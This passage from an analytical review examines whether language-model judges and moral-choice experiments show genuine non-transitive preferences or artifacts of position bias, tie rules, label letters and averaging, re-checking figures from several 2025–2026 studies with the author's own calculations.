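The largest number of cases that remain after the swap, 10 of 181, comes from a prompt that let the judge declare a tie. The definition of non-transitivity includes patterns with ties, and a tie in both orders is neither above nor below one half, so the ten may not all be strict cycles. The 5 of 268 from the same prompt without the tie option are better evidence, because the judge had to pick a winner each time. The judge would have had to answer at random on about 20% of the instructions to produce five such cycles by chance (own calculation). That is a large share, though perhaps not impossible for three chatbots of nearly equal quality.

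Asking for reasoning first made the judge less sensitive to order but doubled the total number of non-transitive cases, from 23 to 47. This suggests that something besides position bias is involved, and noise is a likely cause. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that written reasoning makes a judge's final answer much more certain. If the judge is nearly certain of opposite winners in the two orders, the average is extremely close to one half, and a tiny difference between calls decides the winner. With the tie band, the count rose from 68 to 153 when the judge reasoned first, which is consistent with more averages falling inside the band.

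### School passages and student essays

Counting only wins that hold in both orders should remove strict cycles, and a more recent study shows that it does. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Bruno Brocai and Maria Becker tested six small judges on two collections of 200 texts. One contained school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other contained tenth-grade essays that human raters had scored from 1 to 6. Each judge compared each pair once in each order, and a changed verdict counted as a tie.

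The rate of strict cycles was 0.0% for all six judges on both collections. Most of the other violations were "tie, tie, win".

| Judge | Same winner in both orders, passages | Same winner in both orders, essays | "Tie, tie, win", passages | "Tie, tie, win", essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 79% | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 73% | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 78% | 6.2% | 7.1% |
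| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 83% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 34% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 84% | 7.8% | 4.9% |

According to the no-cycle proof, any judge with fixed values would produce these zeros, however strong its position bias. Chance hardly affects the result for the four Ministral and Gemma judges because they ran in a setting that gives the same answer every time.

If the researchers had shown each pair in only one order, chosen at random, a quarter of Gemma 3 4B's "tie, tie, win" triples would have become cycles. That would have put its cycle rate at about 7% on both collections, before counting triples in which all three pairs tied (own calculation).

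The zeros are weaker evidence that the judges' values are consistent. The published percentages fit a sample of about 240 triples of passages and 225 of essays. Gemma 3 4B picked the same passage in both orders for only 22% of pairs. If those pairs were scattered at random, only two or three of its triples would have had a clear winner in all three pairs, so almost none could have shown a cycle. By the same estimate, the other judges had a clear winner in all three pairs for 40% to 60% of their triples (own calculation), which makes their zeros more informative.

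The remaining violations rise with the number of ties. Across the twelve combinations of judge and collection, the share of non-transitive triples correlates at 0.928 with the share of pairs whose winner changed with the order. Brocai and Becker conclude that non-transitivity largely reflects the same indecision as these changed verdicts. The tie rule would produce such a correlation, but much of it comes from Gemma 3 4B, which changed its verdict far more often than the other judges. Without its two results, the correlation falls to about 0.66 (own calculation).

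A constant bias with evenly spread values explains only some of the "tie, tie, win" rates. For Gemma 3 4B on the passages, it predicts 25%, close to the observed 27.2%. For the other five judges, the observed rates are roughly two to three times the prediction (own calculation). Their bias probably varies between pairs, or the values are more clustered than the calculation assumes.

A constant bias cannot produce triples in which A beats B and B beats C in both orders but A ties with C. Such triples made up less than 1% of the total in eleven of the twelve results, but 4.9% for GPT-5.4 nano on the essays. Noise may explain some of them, since the OpenAI models did not always give the same answer to the same prompt.

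The direction of the bias also changed with the task. When GPT-5.4 mini's verdict depended on the order of the texts, the model favoured the first text in 97% of cases for passages and the second in 97% of cases for essays.

Brocai and Becker interpret a changed verdict as a sign that two texts are too close to call. Most of their results fit this interpretation. For example, GPT-5.4 mini chose the same passage in both orders for 66% of the pairs that the teachers rated closest together and 96% of those they rated furthest apart.

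Gemma 3 4B's reversals are harder to explain by indifference. It changed its verdict on 54% of the passage pairs furthest apart in difficulty when their order was swapped, yet its overall ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers', almost the same as GPT-5.4 nano's 0.69. A model that ranks passages this well is unlikely to be indifferent between very easy and very difficult ones, so the order probably overrode a real preference in many of these pairs.

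### What a recorded tie can hide

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) also recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different winners. For two Llama judges, 85% and 90% of the violations consisted of two ties and a win. The rest included strict cycles and triples in which A beat B, B beat C and A tied with C.

They then replaced the tie rule with one that adds up the judge's probabilities from both orders and picks the verdict with the highest total. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of four-answer sets with at least one violation fell from 11.7% to 2.8%. Most of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from reducing each order's probabilities to a single verdict before combining them.

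The probabilities also help identify the better answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, choose between two answers or call a tie, and compared its verdicts with known preferences. With half credit for ties, accuracy was 56.7% when they took a verdict from each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities first. The two methods give the same result when the orders agree, so the improvement comes from pairs in which the orders disagree. In many of those pairs, the judge had a preference that the tie rule discarded.

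Ties can also hide preferences in newer judges, even when order is not the cause. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers one at a time and gave many pairs equal scores. The researchers then asked it to compare the answers directly, with a tie allowed. Among 3,662 pairs with equal scores but different reference ratings, GPT-5 named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

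*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes pairs of answers with the same content, where a judge should report a tie, from pairs with a moderate difference in quality, where a tie means the judge has missed the difference. When a researcher records a tie because swapping the order of the answers changed the winner, the pair could be either kind.

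## Seven moral values compared by five models

A researcher can avoid most ties by reading the probabilities of the two answers from the model, since these are almost never exactly equal. Katelyn Wasson, Kiwon Song and colleagues did this with moral choices in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They tested each presentation order separately and found many cycles, as well as rankings that changed when the options swapped places. When they averaged all the data for each model, most of the cycles disappeared. They call the averaged rankings an artifact of aggregation. But if position bias caused the cycles, then the cycles are the artifact, and averaging over the two orders removes them.

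The experiment used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers represented each principle with one-sentence stories in which someone violates it, and grouped the stories into six blocks, from most to least severe according to human ratings. In the first block, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and a man stops his wife from leaving home (liberty). In the last block, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler (physical care) and a mayor calls the neighbouring town much better (loyalty).

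Each block has seven stories, which form 21 pairs. The researchers queried GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026. They turned reasoning off because they needed the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the reply. These probabilities give the choice rate for each pair without repeated questions, so chance variation from a small sample cannot explain a cycle here.

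### Sixty sets of choices

Five models, six blocks and two orders give 60 sets of 21 rates. Wasson and colleagues applied three tests to each set:

- The majority test requires the winners of the 21 pairs to form a ranking. This is weak stochastic transitivity, applied to all 35 triples.
- The 90% test also requires every winner to have a rate of at least 90%.
- The mixture test asks whether some mixture of rankings could produce the rates. A program takes all 5,040 possible rankings of the seven principles and looks for weights that reproduce the 21 rates. Every triple must satisfy the triangle inequality, and with seven options there are further conditions.

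The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed.

| Model | Majority test | 90% test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 passes on the majority test are far more than chance would produce, since answers chosen by coin toss would pass in about one set out of 400 (own calculation).

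People did better than the models on similar questions. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues tested the moral choices of 28 people in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), and everyone's data were consistent with both the majority test and the mixture test, though a version that allowed very little error performed poorly. The comparison is uneven because researchers can only estimate a person's rates from a limited number of answers, so a test on human data has to allow for sampling error. Wasson and colleagues read the models' rates directly, so a model can fail the majority test because one rate is 49.9% instead of 50%.

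### How order alone can fail the mixture test

Position bias can make a model with consistent values fail the mixture test. Suppose a model values three options, A, B and C, equally and picks whichever of a pair is shown first at rate p. If A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A, the rates of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 3p. This sum exceeds the limit of 2 when p is above two thirds, which corresponds to a bias of 0.69 (own calculation).

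Some current models are near or above that threshold. The strongest lean in *PerSo* is 65.5% towards the second option. At that rate, a ring of three equally valued options would give a sum of 1.97 and just pass. Xu and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5.1 implies a rate of 72%, which would give 2.16 and fail (own calculation). Both figures come from other tasks, so they show only that biases of this size are realistic.

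With seven options and a random order for each pair, nearly every draw contains at least one ring. A model that valued all seven equally and had a bias above 0.69 would therefore almost always fail. The same model would always pass if all pairs followed the order of one list, because a mix of rankings could then produce its choices. For example, choosing the higher option on the list 80% of the time is equivalent to following the list 60% of the time and a random ranking the other 40% (own calculation).

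List order can still cause a failure when the values differ. Suppose P, Q and R are listed in that order and have values of 0, 2 and 4, with a bias of 5 toward the earlier option. P beats Q and Q beats R 95% of the time, while R beats P only 27% of the time. The majorities form the ranking P, Q, R, so the set passes the majority test, even though this ranking is the reverse of the true one. The three rates sum to 2.17, so the set fails the mixture test (own calculation). In the experiment, 23 of the 60 sets passed the majority test and failed the mixture test.

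Position bias is one possible cause of those 23 failures, but very confident answers also make the mixture test hard to pass. If a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 98% of the time to pass. If it picked A over C only 90% of the time, it would pass the 90% test and fail the mixture test (own calculation). At least three of the eight sets that passed the 90% test failed the mixture test, including GPT-5.2's fourth block in reversed order. GPT-5.2 gave the same ranking for that block in both orders, so failing the mixture test doesn't mean a model lacks a stable ranking.

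### Rankings that turn upside down

Comparing the original and reversed orders for each block of each model gives 30 comparisons. In 26 of them, reversing the order changed the ranking or the list of cyclic triples. Wasson and colleagues consider this instability more clearly undesirable than differences between blocks, because the stories are identical.

The figure of 26 includes both very small and very large changes, because one switched pair is enough to count. In the blocks where both orders gave a ranking, GPT-5.2 changed the winner in 4 of 105 pairs, DeepSeek in 9 of 84, Grok in 38 of 42, Gemini in 37 of 42 and Llama 4 in 20 of 21 (own calculation from the published rankings). Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half of the pairs, so the last three models nearly reversed their rankings when the order changed.

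A strong position bias can produce mirror-image rankings, depending on how the researchers set the original order of the values in each pair. They do not say in the Methods section whether they took that order from a single list or chose it separately for each pair. If the bias decided every pair, a single list would produce a false ranking that reverses when the order is reversed, while choosing each pair's order at random would leave only 0.24% of sets of comparisons without cycles.

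The published rankings fit neither version well. Random orders are unlikely to explain the five blocks in which Grok, Gemini and Llama 4 formed a ranking in both orders while nearly every pair switched. One list could explain them, but if the bias were constant, any pair that switched should do so in the same direction in every block. Yet in block 1 Grok treated the liberty violation as worse than the physical-care violation in the original order and as less bad in the reversed order, and in block 4 it did the opposite.

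A separate list for each block doesn't fit the results either, if all models saw the same prompts. In block 5, Gemini and Llama 4 both switched on 19 pairs, in the same direction on 17 and in opposite directions on two, one of which was physical care against sanctity (own calculation). The size or direction of the bias would therefore have to vary between pairs.

The rankings from the original order also look like judgments about the stories. GPT-5.2's rankings barely depend on order, so they are a useful reference. In the four blocks where Grok or Gemini produced near-mirror images, the original ranking differed from GPT-5.2's in at most two of the 21 pairs, and in one block it was identical (own calculation). Position could have decided nearly all of those pairs only if the experiment presented the stories in roughly GPT-5.2's order of gravity.

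A scoring error is another possible explanation. When the order is reversed, "1" refers to the other story, so the analysis has to switch the labels back. If it failed to do so for these three models, their rankings in the reversed order would appear upside down. Flipping those rankings back leaves only one pair that differs from the original order in Grok's block 1, Gemini's block 5 and Llama 4's block 5 (own calculation).

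However, the averaged rankings are evidence against a scoring error. Scoring half the data backwards should have cancelled most of the models' preferences, but the averaged rankings for Gemini and Grok are close to GPT-5.2's. The researchers have published the raw probabilities, so anyone can check. Such an error would affect the 26 changes and the averages, but not the 36, 8 and 13 passes, because a reversed ranking is still a ranking.

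### Averaging over orders and averaging over stories

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 rates for each pair of principles, which came from six blocks and two orders. On these averages, every model except Llama 4 passed the majority and mixture tests, but none passed the 90% test. The four models that passed ranked physical-care violations as worst and loyalty violations as least bad, and they differed little in how they ranked the rest.

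The researchers argue that this shared hierarchy is an illusion. Gemini passes the mixture test after averaging, although none of its 12 separate sets passes. They add that the averaged rankings match none of the models' individual rankings.

That last statement is wrong for GPT-5.2. Its averaged ranking is physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty, and the paper lists the same ranking for block 4 in both orders. For the other models, the closest individual ranking orders one (DeepSeek and Grok) or two (Gemini) of the 21 pairs differently from the average (own calculation). With 5,040 possible rankings, the lack of an exact match is weak evidence that averaging created the structure.

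The averages are taken over both presentation orders and blocks. Averaging over the two orders of a pair keeps the stories the same, and it recovers the ranking if the position bias is equally strong for both options. Averaging over blocks combines different stories. For example, the fairness violation is a professor giving a bad grade out of dislike in block 1 and someone cheating strangers at cards in block 4. There may be good reason for a model to rank these two violations differently relative to a breach of liberty, and the average would hide the difference.

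Averaging over blocks can even create a cycle. In the paper's example, the rates for x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a ranking, but their averages, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, form a cycle.

Passing the mixture test after averaging shows little, as the researchers rightly say. The average of sets of rates that pass always passes, and averaging can turn failures into passes. Averaging also tends to pull rates towards one half, and any triple whose rates all lie between one third and two thirds satisfies the triangle inequality. A model with no preferences and a strong position bias would average exactly one half on every pair and pass.

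The averaged rankings do appear to contain information, however, whereas such a model would not produce a meaningful ranking. Adding up the human severity ratings over the six blocks ranks the seven principles. GPT-5.2's and Gemini's averaged rankings disagree with that human ranking on three of the 21 pairs, DeepSeek's on four and Grok's on five, while unrelated rankings would disagree on 10.5 on average (own calculation). Averaging alone would not produce this agreement with human judgments of how serious the stories are.

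The models may be responding to the severity of the stories rather than ranking the principles themselves. People rated the physical-care story as more severe than the loyalty story in every block, by about one point on a five-point scale. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

Members of the same group had earlier pooled answers from both orders before testing for transitivity. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) asked ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to choose between simple gambles. They combined ten answers in each order for each pair, and ran 600 tests across models, sets of gambles and question formats. Only 11 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and ten of those were mixture tests.

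These results fit the view that pooling removes cycles caused by order, but they support it only weakly. The moral study counted any departure as a failure, whereas the other study used a statistical test that required substantial evidence. The two studies also used different models and questions.

### Llama 4's averaged choices

Llama 4 is the exception, because its averaged data fail both the majority test and the mixture test. The paper lists 11 of the 35 triples as cyclic. If coin tosses decided all 21 pairs, the average would be 8.75 cyclic triples by Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's formula, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. Seven options can produce at most 14 cyclic triples.

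The list of 11 cyclic triples appears to be incomplete. These triples determine the winners of 19 of the 21 pairs, except that all 19 results could be reversed together. The other two pairs are liberty against physical care and liberty against sanctity. Whichever value wins each of them, at least one more triple forms a cycle, so the true number is 12 or 13. Deciding every pair by coin toss would produce 12 or more cycles about 15% of the time (own calculation). By this measure, Llama 4's averaged choices are about as cyclic as random ones.

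Llama 4's separate sets are much more orderly. The paper lists 14 cyclic triples across all 12 sets, or just over one per set (own calculation). Picking winners at random would have produced far more. So Llama 4's choices have considerable structure within each order, but averaging removes most of it.

If the structure came mainly from presentation order, averaging should cancel it. A position bias that is equally strong for both options leaves the true ranking intact, no matter how small the remaining margins are, and these rates contain no sampling noise. This kind of bias therefore cannot explain the cycles in the average unless the rankings also differ between blocks.

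Differences between blocks are unlikely to be enough to explain the cycles. If the six blocks had unrelated rankings, averaging them would produce cycles in at most about 9% of triples, or three of the 35 (own calculation, using the limit for a large number of random rankings). Llama 4's averaged rates also can't all be close to one half, because they would then pass the mixture test, which they fail.

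Something else must be pushing some pairs clearly in one direction. Coming first might help some stories much more than others, so that averaging the two orders doesn't cancel the position bias. The model may also have inconsistent preferences. Or the analysis may have scored the reversed answers backwards, in which case averaging would cancel the model's preferences and keep its position bias. With a random order for each pair, a strong bias would then produce about as many cycles as coin tosses.

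### Averaging the two orders within each block

Averaging the two orders within each block, while keeping the blocks separate, would help settle the dispute over aggregation. This would give 30 sets, six for each model. If an equal position bias for both options is the only cause of the cycles, all 30 should pass the majority test. For the mixture test, it would be better to average the log-odds of the two orders than the rates, because with a constant bias this returns the rates of an unbiased model, which always pass.

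Any cycles that remained in these sets would be evidence of real inconsistency, or of a position effect that is stronger for some stories than for others. If the cycles disappeared but the six rankings differed, the model's preferences would be consistent within each block, and only the average over blocks would be misleading. The published probabilities are enough for this analysis.

The published results suggest that at least two of the 30 sets would fail. In block 2, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each have one cyclic triple in the original order and the same one in the reversed order. Both models form a cycle among a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog (emotional care), a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech (authority) and a former general saying he would never buy an American product (loyalty).

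If three options form a cycle in both presentation orders, either all three winners stay the same or all three switch, because changing one or two results breaks the cycle. In any other block with a ranking in both orders, GPT-5.2 switched on at most two of the 21 pairs and DeepSeek on at most three (own calculation). All three winners therefore probably stayed the same here, which would make this an order-robust cycle that would remain after averaging.

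In nine of GPT-5.2's ten other rankings, these three principles are all among the bottom four (own calculation). Pokharel and colleagues show that when choices are noisy, most cycles should occur among options close in rank, so these three values may well be nearly equal. But near-equality combined with a position bias that is the same for both stories can't produce a cycle that survives the swap. The raw probabilities would show how large the margins are. A cycle with rates of 51% could depend on a trivial detail of the wording, while one with rates of 80% would be much stronger evidence that the model has no consistent ranking of these three stories.

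## Moral Machine dilemmas: inconsistency left after both orders are shown

The cycle that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each formed in both orders involved only three stories. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) make a much broader case that position bias and noise do not explain all inconsistency. They showed seven models every pair in both orders, pooled the answers, and still found choices that a single ranking does not explain well. They propose that a model has several internally consistent rankings and draws each answer from one of them.

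### Fifty people and a runaway car

The models, all with open weights, were DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each compared 50 items, two at a time, on four tasks. Two tasks have right answers: picking the US city with more people and picking the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. The third is picking the funnier joke.

The fourth uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Each item is a kind of pedestrian, such as a male athlete or an old woman, and some items include a crossing signal that shows whether the person is obeying the law. The model chooses which of two people to sacrifice, and the person it sacrifices "beats" the other.

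Fifty items make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. The researchers used four versions of the instructions, which differed in their wording and in whether they gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian for the jokes. They used each version with both orders of the items, which made eight conditions per pair. They asked the question equally often in each condition and pooled the answers for the main analysis.

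Their test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. It ranks the items by Borda count, which is each item's average win rate against all the others. For every triple A, B, C in that order, it records how far A's win rate over C falls below the larger of A's win rate over B and B's win rate over C, or zero if there is no shortfall. The score is the average over all triples.

Random variation alone would cause some shortfall, so the test needs a baseline. Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the difference between the two Borda counts. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls as the difference grows, so the baseline does not depend on the logistic formula. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets from the curve, with the same number of answers per pair as in the experiment. The excess is the observed shortfall minus the average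 shortfall in the artificial data.

An excess over the baseline can occur without a cycle. Chawla and colleagues adapted their baseline from *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024), which illustrates the difference. Suppose A leads B by α and B leads C by α, so A leads C by 2α. Now add a cyclic effect β in favour of A over B, B over C and C over A. A then leads B by α + β but leads C by only 2α − β. Strong transitivity fails when α is below 2β, while a cycle appears only when α is below β/2. If β is 0.5, for example, any α between 0.25 and 1 violates strong transitivity without producing a cycle.

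The measure can also miss a cycle. In the earlier example, which listed options with values of 0, 0.5 and 1 from worst to best and had a bias of 0.6, the majorities formed a cycle. The shortfall is still zero (own calculation), because the Borda counts give the true ranking and the best option beats the worst 60% of the time, more often than the best beats the middle option or the middle option beats the worst.

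### Excesses in every model

On the pooled data, the test rejected the baseline for nearly every combination of model and task. One triple from GPT-OSS 20B forms a cycle. The model sacrifices the male athlete rather than the male executive, and the executive rather than the old woman, but strongly prefers to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues also ran the test within each of the eight conditions. On the Moral Machine task, the average shortfall was larger than the baseline predicts in every condition. The median excess across the eight ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B.

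Statistical significance says little about size here. Qwen 3.6 35B had an excess of only 0.0002 on city populations, and that was significant too.

The table gives the median excess for people and cities, along with the number of rankings that Chawla and colleagues estimated for each model.

| Model | Excess, people | Rankings, people | Excess, cities | Rankings, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.026 | 3.9 | 0.017 | 2.2 |
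| Gemma 4 31B | 0.033 | 1.0 | 0.011 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.039 | 2.8 | 0.030 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.078 | 4.9 | 0.017 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.086 | 2.9 | 0.0002 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.086 | 1.9 | 0.024 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.092 | 2.4 | 0.063 | 4.9 |

### Answers drawn from several rankings

A chooser with several consistent rankings can produce a cycle, as the adviser with three teaching buildings did. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings for a third of its answers, with the person it would sacrifice first at the top:

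- athlete, executive, old woman
- executive, old woman, athlete
- old woman, athlete, executive

Two of the three rankings place the athlete above the executive, two place the executive above the old woman, and two place the old woman above the athlete. These two-to-one majorities form the same cycle as GPT-OSS's. Two strict rankings could not produce this cycle, because the majority would follow the one used more often wherever they disagree.

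The triangle inequality limits how strong such a cycle can be. If the model sacrifices the old woman rather than the athlete 90% of the time, the other two rates in the cycle can sum to at most 110% (own calculation). Drawing from rankings can therefore explain a cycle with one strong preference, but not a cycle with three.

Chawla and colleagues compare their "parliament of thoughts" to voting, but their formula describes a lottery in which one member decides each answer. If the members voted on every pair, the three rankings above would produce the same cycle with rates of 100%, which no mixture of rankings can match. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a voting model of this kind, in which the option that is better on most attributes wins. A chooser who worked that way would not base any single answer on a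 consistent ranking. Chawla and colleagues mention comparison on several attributes as a possible cause of intransitivity but do not test it.

The formula they fitted is an extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

chance of choosing i over j = the sum over all rankings k of πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × s(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Here πₖ is the share of answers drawn from ranking k, θᵢₖ is the value of item i in that ranking, and αₖ is the share of answers that the model in effect decides by coin toss. Chawla and colleagues added αₖ because models often refuse to choose or say they are picking at random. They allowed up to five rankings.

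The table gives the effective number of rankings, which depends on how evenly the answers are spread across them. Two rankings with equal shares count as 2, while a ranking that is almost never used adds almost nothing. Human answers to the same dilemmas fell into three rankings with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.6.

The main human ranking favors saving children and pregnant women, and the second favors saving doctors, executives and other people of high status. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking that resembles the main human one. Gemma 3 12B has two rankings, both hard to interpret as moral outlooks. One favors saving a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller. Rankings like these may describe the pattern of answers well without representing anything like a system of values.

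DeepSeek-R1's 4.9 rankings are close to the maximum of five. In tests on artificial data, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five, so the estimate of 4.9 is uncertain. The fit for Qwen 2.5 14B on people also did not converge properly.

If several rankings caused the excess, models with a larger excess should tend to have more rankings. On the Moral Machine task, the correlation between the two is only 0.07 across the seven models (own calculation). Seven models provide only weak evidence, especially since the excesses come from single conditions and the rankings from pooled data.

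The method found only one ranking in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, yet the excess in those cases was still between 0.011 and 0.077. The largest excess among them was for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model with no knowledge of half-lives falls back on one uninformative ranking. Such a model also has little except each isotope's position and label to base its choices on.

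Other evidence on moral choices gives less support to a mixture of rankings. *Do large language models rank moral values?* found that such a mixture could reproduce only 13 of the 60 sets of rates.

### What the balanced data rule out

As shown earlier, a constant position bias cannot create a cycle or break strong transitivity once both orders count equally. It therefore cannot explain the cycle of athlete, executive and old woman, or the excess in the pooled data.

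Chawla and colleagues rely on a different check to rule out order effects, testing within each of the eight conditions. The excess remains there, so they conclude that order is not the cause. But holding the order fixed removes only the inconsistency created by mixing the two orders. It leaves the position bias itself in place, and that bias distorts the results most when only one order is used.

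In four of the conditions, the item with the lower number on the researchers' list always comes first, and in the other four it always comes second. Each condition is therefore a list design, where a constant bias can break strong transitivity, as in the earlier example of the list C, B, A.

The effect is probably small, though. A constant bias of 10% of the range would produce an excess of about 0.004 (own calculation), less than a fifth of the smallest excess on the Moral Machine task. This assumes that the values are evenly spread, the list is in random order, the win rate rises in a straight line with the value gap, and there are enough answers to ignore random variation. A constant bias would have to be much larger to matter, and even then it would not explain the pooled results.

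A more suitable check would average the two orders before running the test. An appendix defines such an average, but the paper gives no results for it. The pooled data are close to this average, differing only where the researchers discarded unusable answers. But the paper reports detailed figures only for the separate conditions, so the size of the excess after balancing the orders is unclear.

Showing both orders also doesn't remove the effects of position biases that vary from pair to pair. As in the earlier examples with a bias in only one pair, these biases can make the averaged rates violate strong transitivity even when the values form a ranking, so they could explain an excess of violations. But they can't reverse a majority unless coming first helps one item in a pair more than the other, so without that difference they can't explain the GPT-OSS cycle.

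### Letters that may stay with their items

Label bias could explain both. The researchers replaced the usual labels with random letters so that no item would always have a label the model tends to choose. Whether this works depends on how often they drew new letters.

The published algorithm draws two letters for each pair before it goes through the four instructions and two orders. It then scores each answer by whether it matches the letter "assigned to item i". If this description is literal, the athlete might be K and the executive T in all eight conditions. As shown earlier, drawing letters only once per pair can produce cycles that remain after both orders are shown.

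The appendix is less clear. It describes "randomly sampled label letters at inference time", which could mean new letters for every question. The effects of the letters would then largely average out. They would also cancel if the letters stayed in place when the items were swapped. The appendix does not specify which of these the experiment did.

The paper's introduction lists labels among the biases the researchers controlled for. But the appendix on controls explains only how to repeat the test with fixed labels, and adds that the present analysis concentrates on instructions and order.

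A fairly strong label bias could account for the size of the excesses. Suppose the letters favour one item in each pair at random, always by the same amount. In a triple ranked A, B, C, there can be a shortfall only if the letters favour C over A and also favour either A over B or B over C. With evenly spread values and a straight-line win rate, as before, the average excess is as follows (own calculation):

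| Advantage from the letter, as a share of the range of values | Excess |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011 |
| 20% | 0.033 |
| 30% | 0.057 |
| 40% | 0.079 |
| 50% | 0.099 |

To produce the excesses on the Moral Machine task, 0.026 to 0.092, a letter would need an advantage of about 17% to 46% of the range. The lower end seems plausible for a small model, but at the upper end the letter would outweigh the difference between most pairs of people.

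Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested Llama 2 7B on almost the same task. They gave it 50,000 Moral Machine scenarios, each with two outcomes labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". When they exchanged the labels but left the outcomes in place, the model strongly preferred "Case 1" whatever it contained. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed. This shows that labels can decide moral choices of this kind, though Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 may not have a similar bias.

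### One ranking with uneven uncertainty

Chawla and colleagues claim that their test rules out any single ranking, however noisy, but the test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item. Makhijani and Ugander explain that transitivity depends on this assumption and on the noise being independent between items.

Suppose a model is comparing three cities. Its estimates for A, B and C average 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, so it is much less certain about C. Under the formula from *Utility Engineering*, which gives each item its own spread, the model picks A over B 92% of the time, B over C 63% and A over C 74% (own calculation). Strong transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 92% of the time, so it falls short by 18 percentage points, even though its average estimates rank the cities consistently.

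Spreads of that symmetrical kind cannot produce a cycle, but lopsided noise can. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of Efron's dice, a set of four dice with unusual numbers. Three of them are enough to form a cycle:

- Die A has a 4 on four faces and a 0 on two.
- Die B has a 3 on every face.
- Die C has a 6 on two faces and a 2 on four.

Die A beats die B two thirds of the time, B beats die C two thirds of the time, and C beats A five ninths of the time (own calculation). Yet C has the highest average roll, at 3.33, followed by B at 3 and A at 2.67.

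Each roll of all three dice gives a ranking, so a mixture of rankings would fit the results perfectly. But the rankings differ because the values of A and C vary independently, and nothing in the dice corresponds to competing outlooks. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, which can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items. They also note that they have no evidence for the rankings beyond the choices themselves, and suggest looking for the rankings in the models' written reasoning.

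### Cities, isotopes and unseen pairs

Three further results in the paper bear on whether position and labels could explain the excess.

Chawla and colleagues also found excesses on the factual tasks, where a well-informed model should be consistent. This alone is weak evidence about the cause, since position bias can also decide the answer when a model is unsure which of two cities is larger. All six models with published figures for both factual tasks had a larger excess on half-lives than on cities. Position bias would produce this pattern because half-lives are less familiar, so more pairs would be close calls. Confusion about the facts would also produce it.

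The researchers selected the cities from largest to smallest. If they also numbered them that way, the larger city always came first in four conditions and always came second in the other four. For a model that ranks the cities correctly, a constant position bias would then add the same amount to every gap or subtract it from every gap, and the widest gap would still have the highest rate. The bias would produce an excess only if it exceeded about half the range of values and reversed the ranking (own calculation, for evenly spread values). DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4 scored the cities largely in line with their true populations, yet had excesses of 0.017 and 0.011. A constant position bias is therefore an unlikely cause, though a label bias is still possible.

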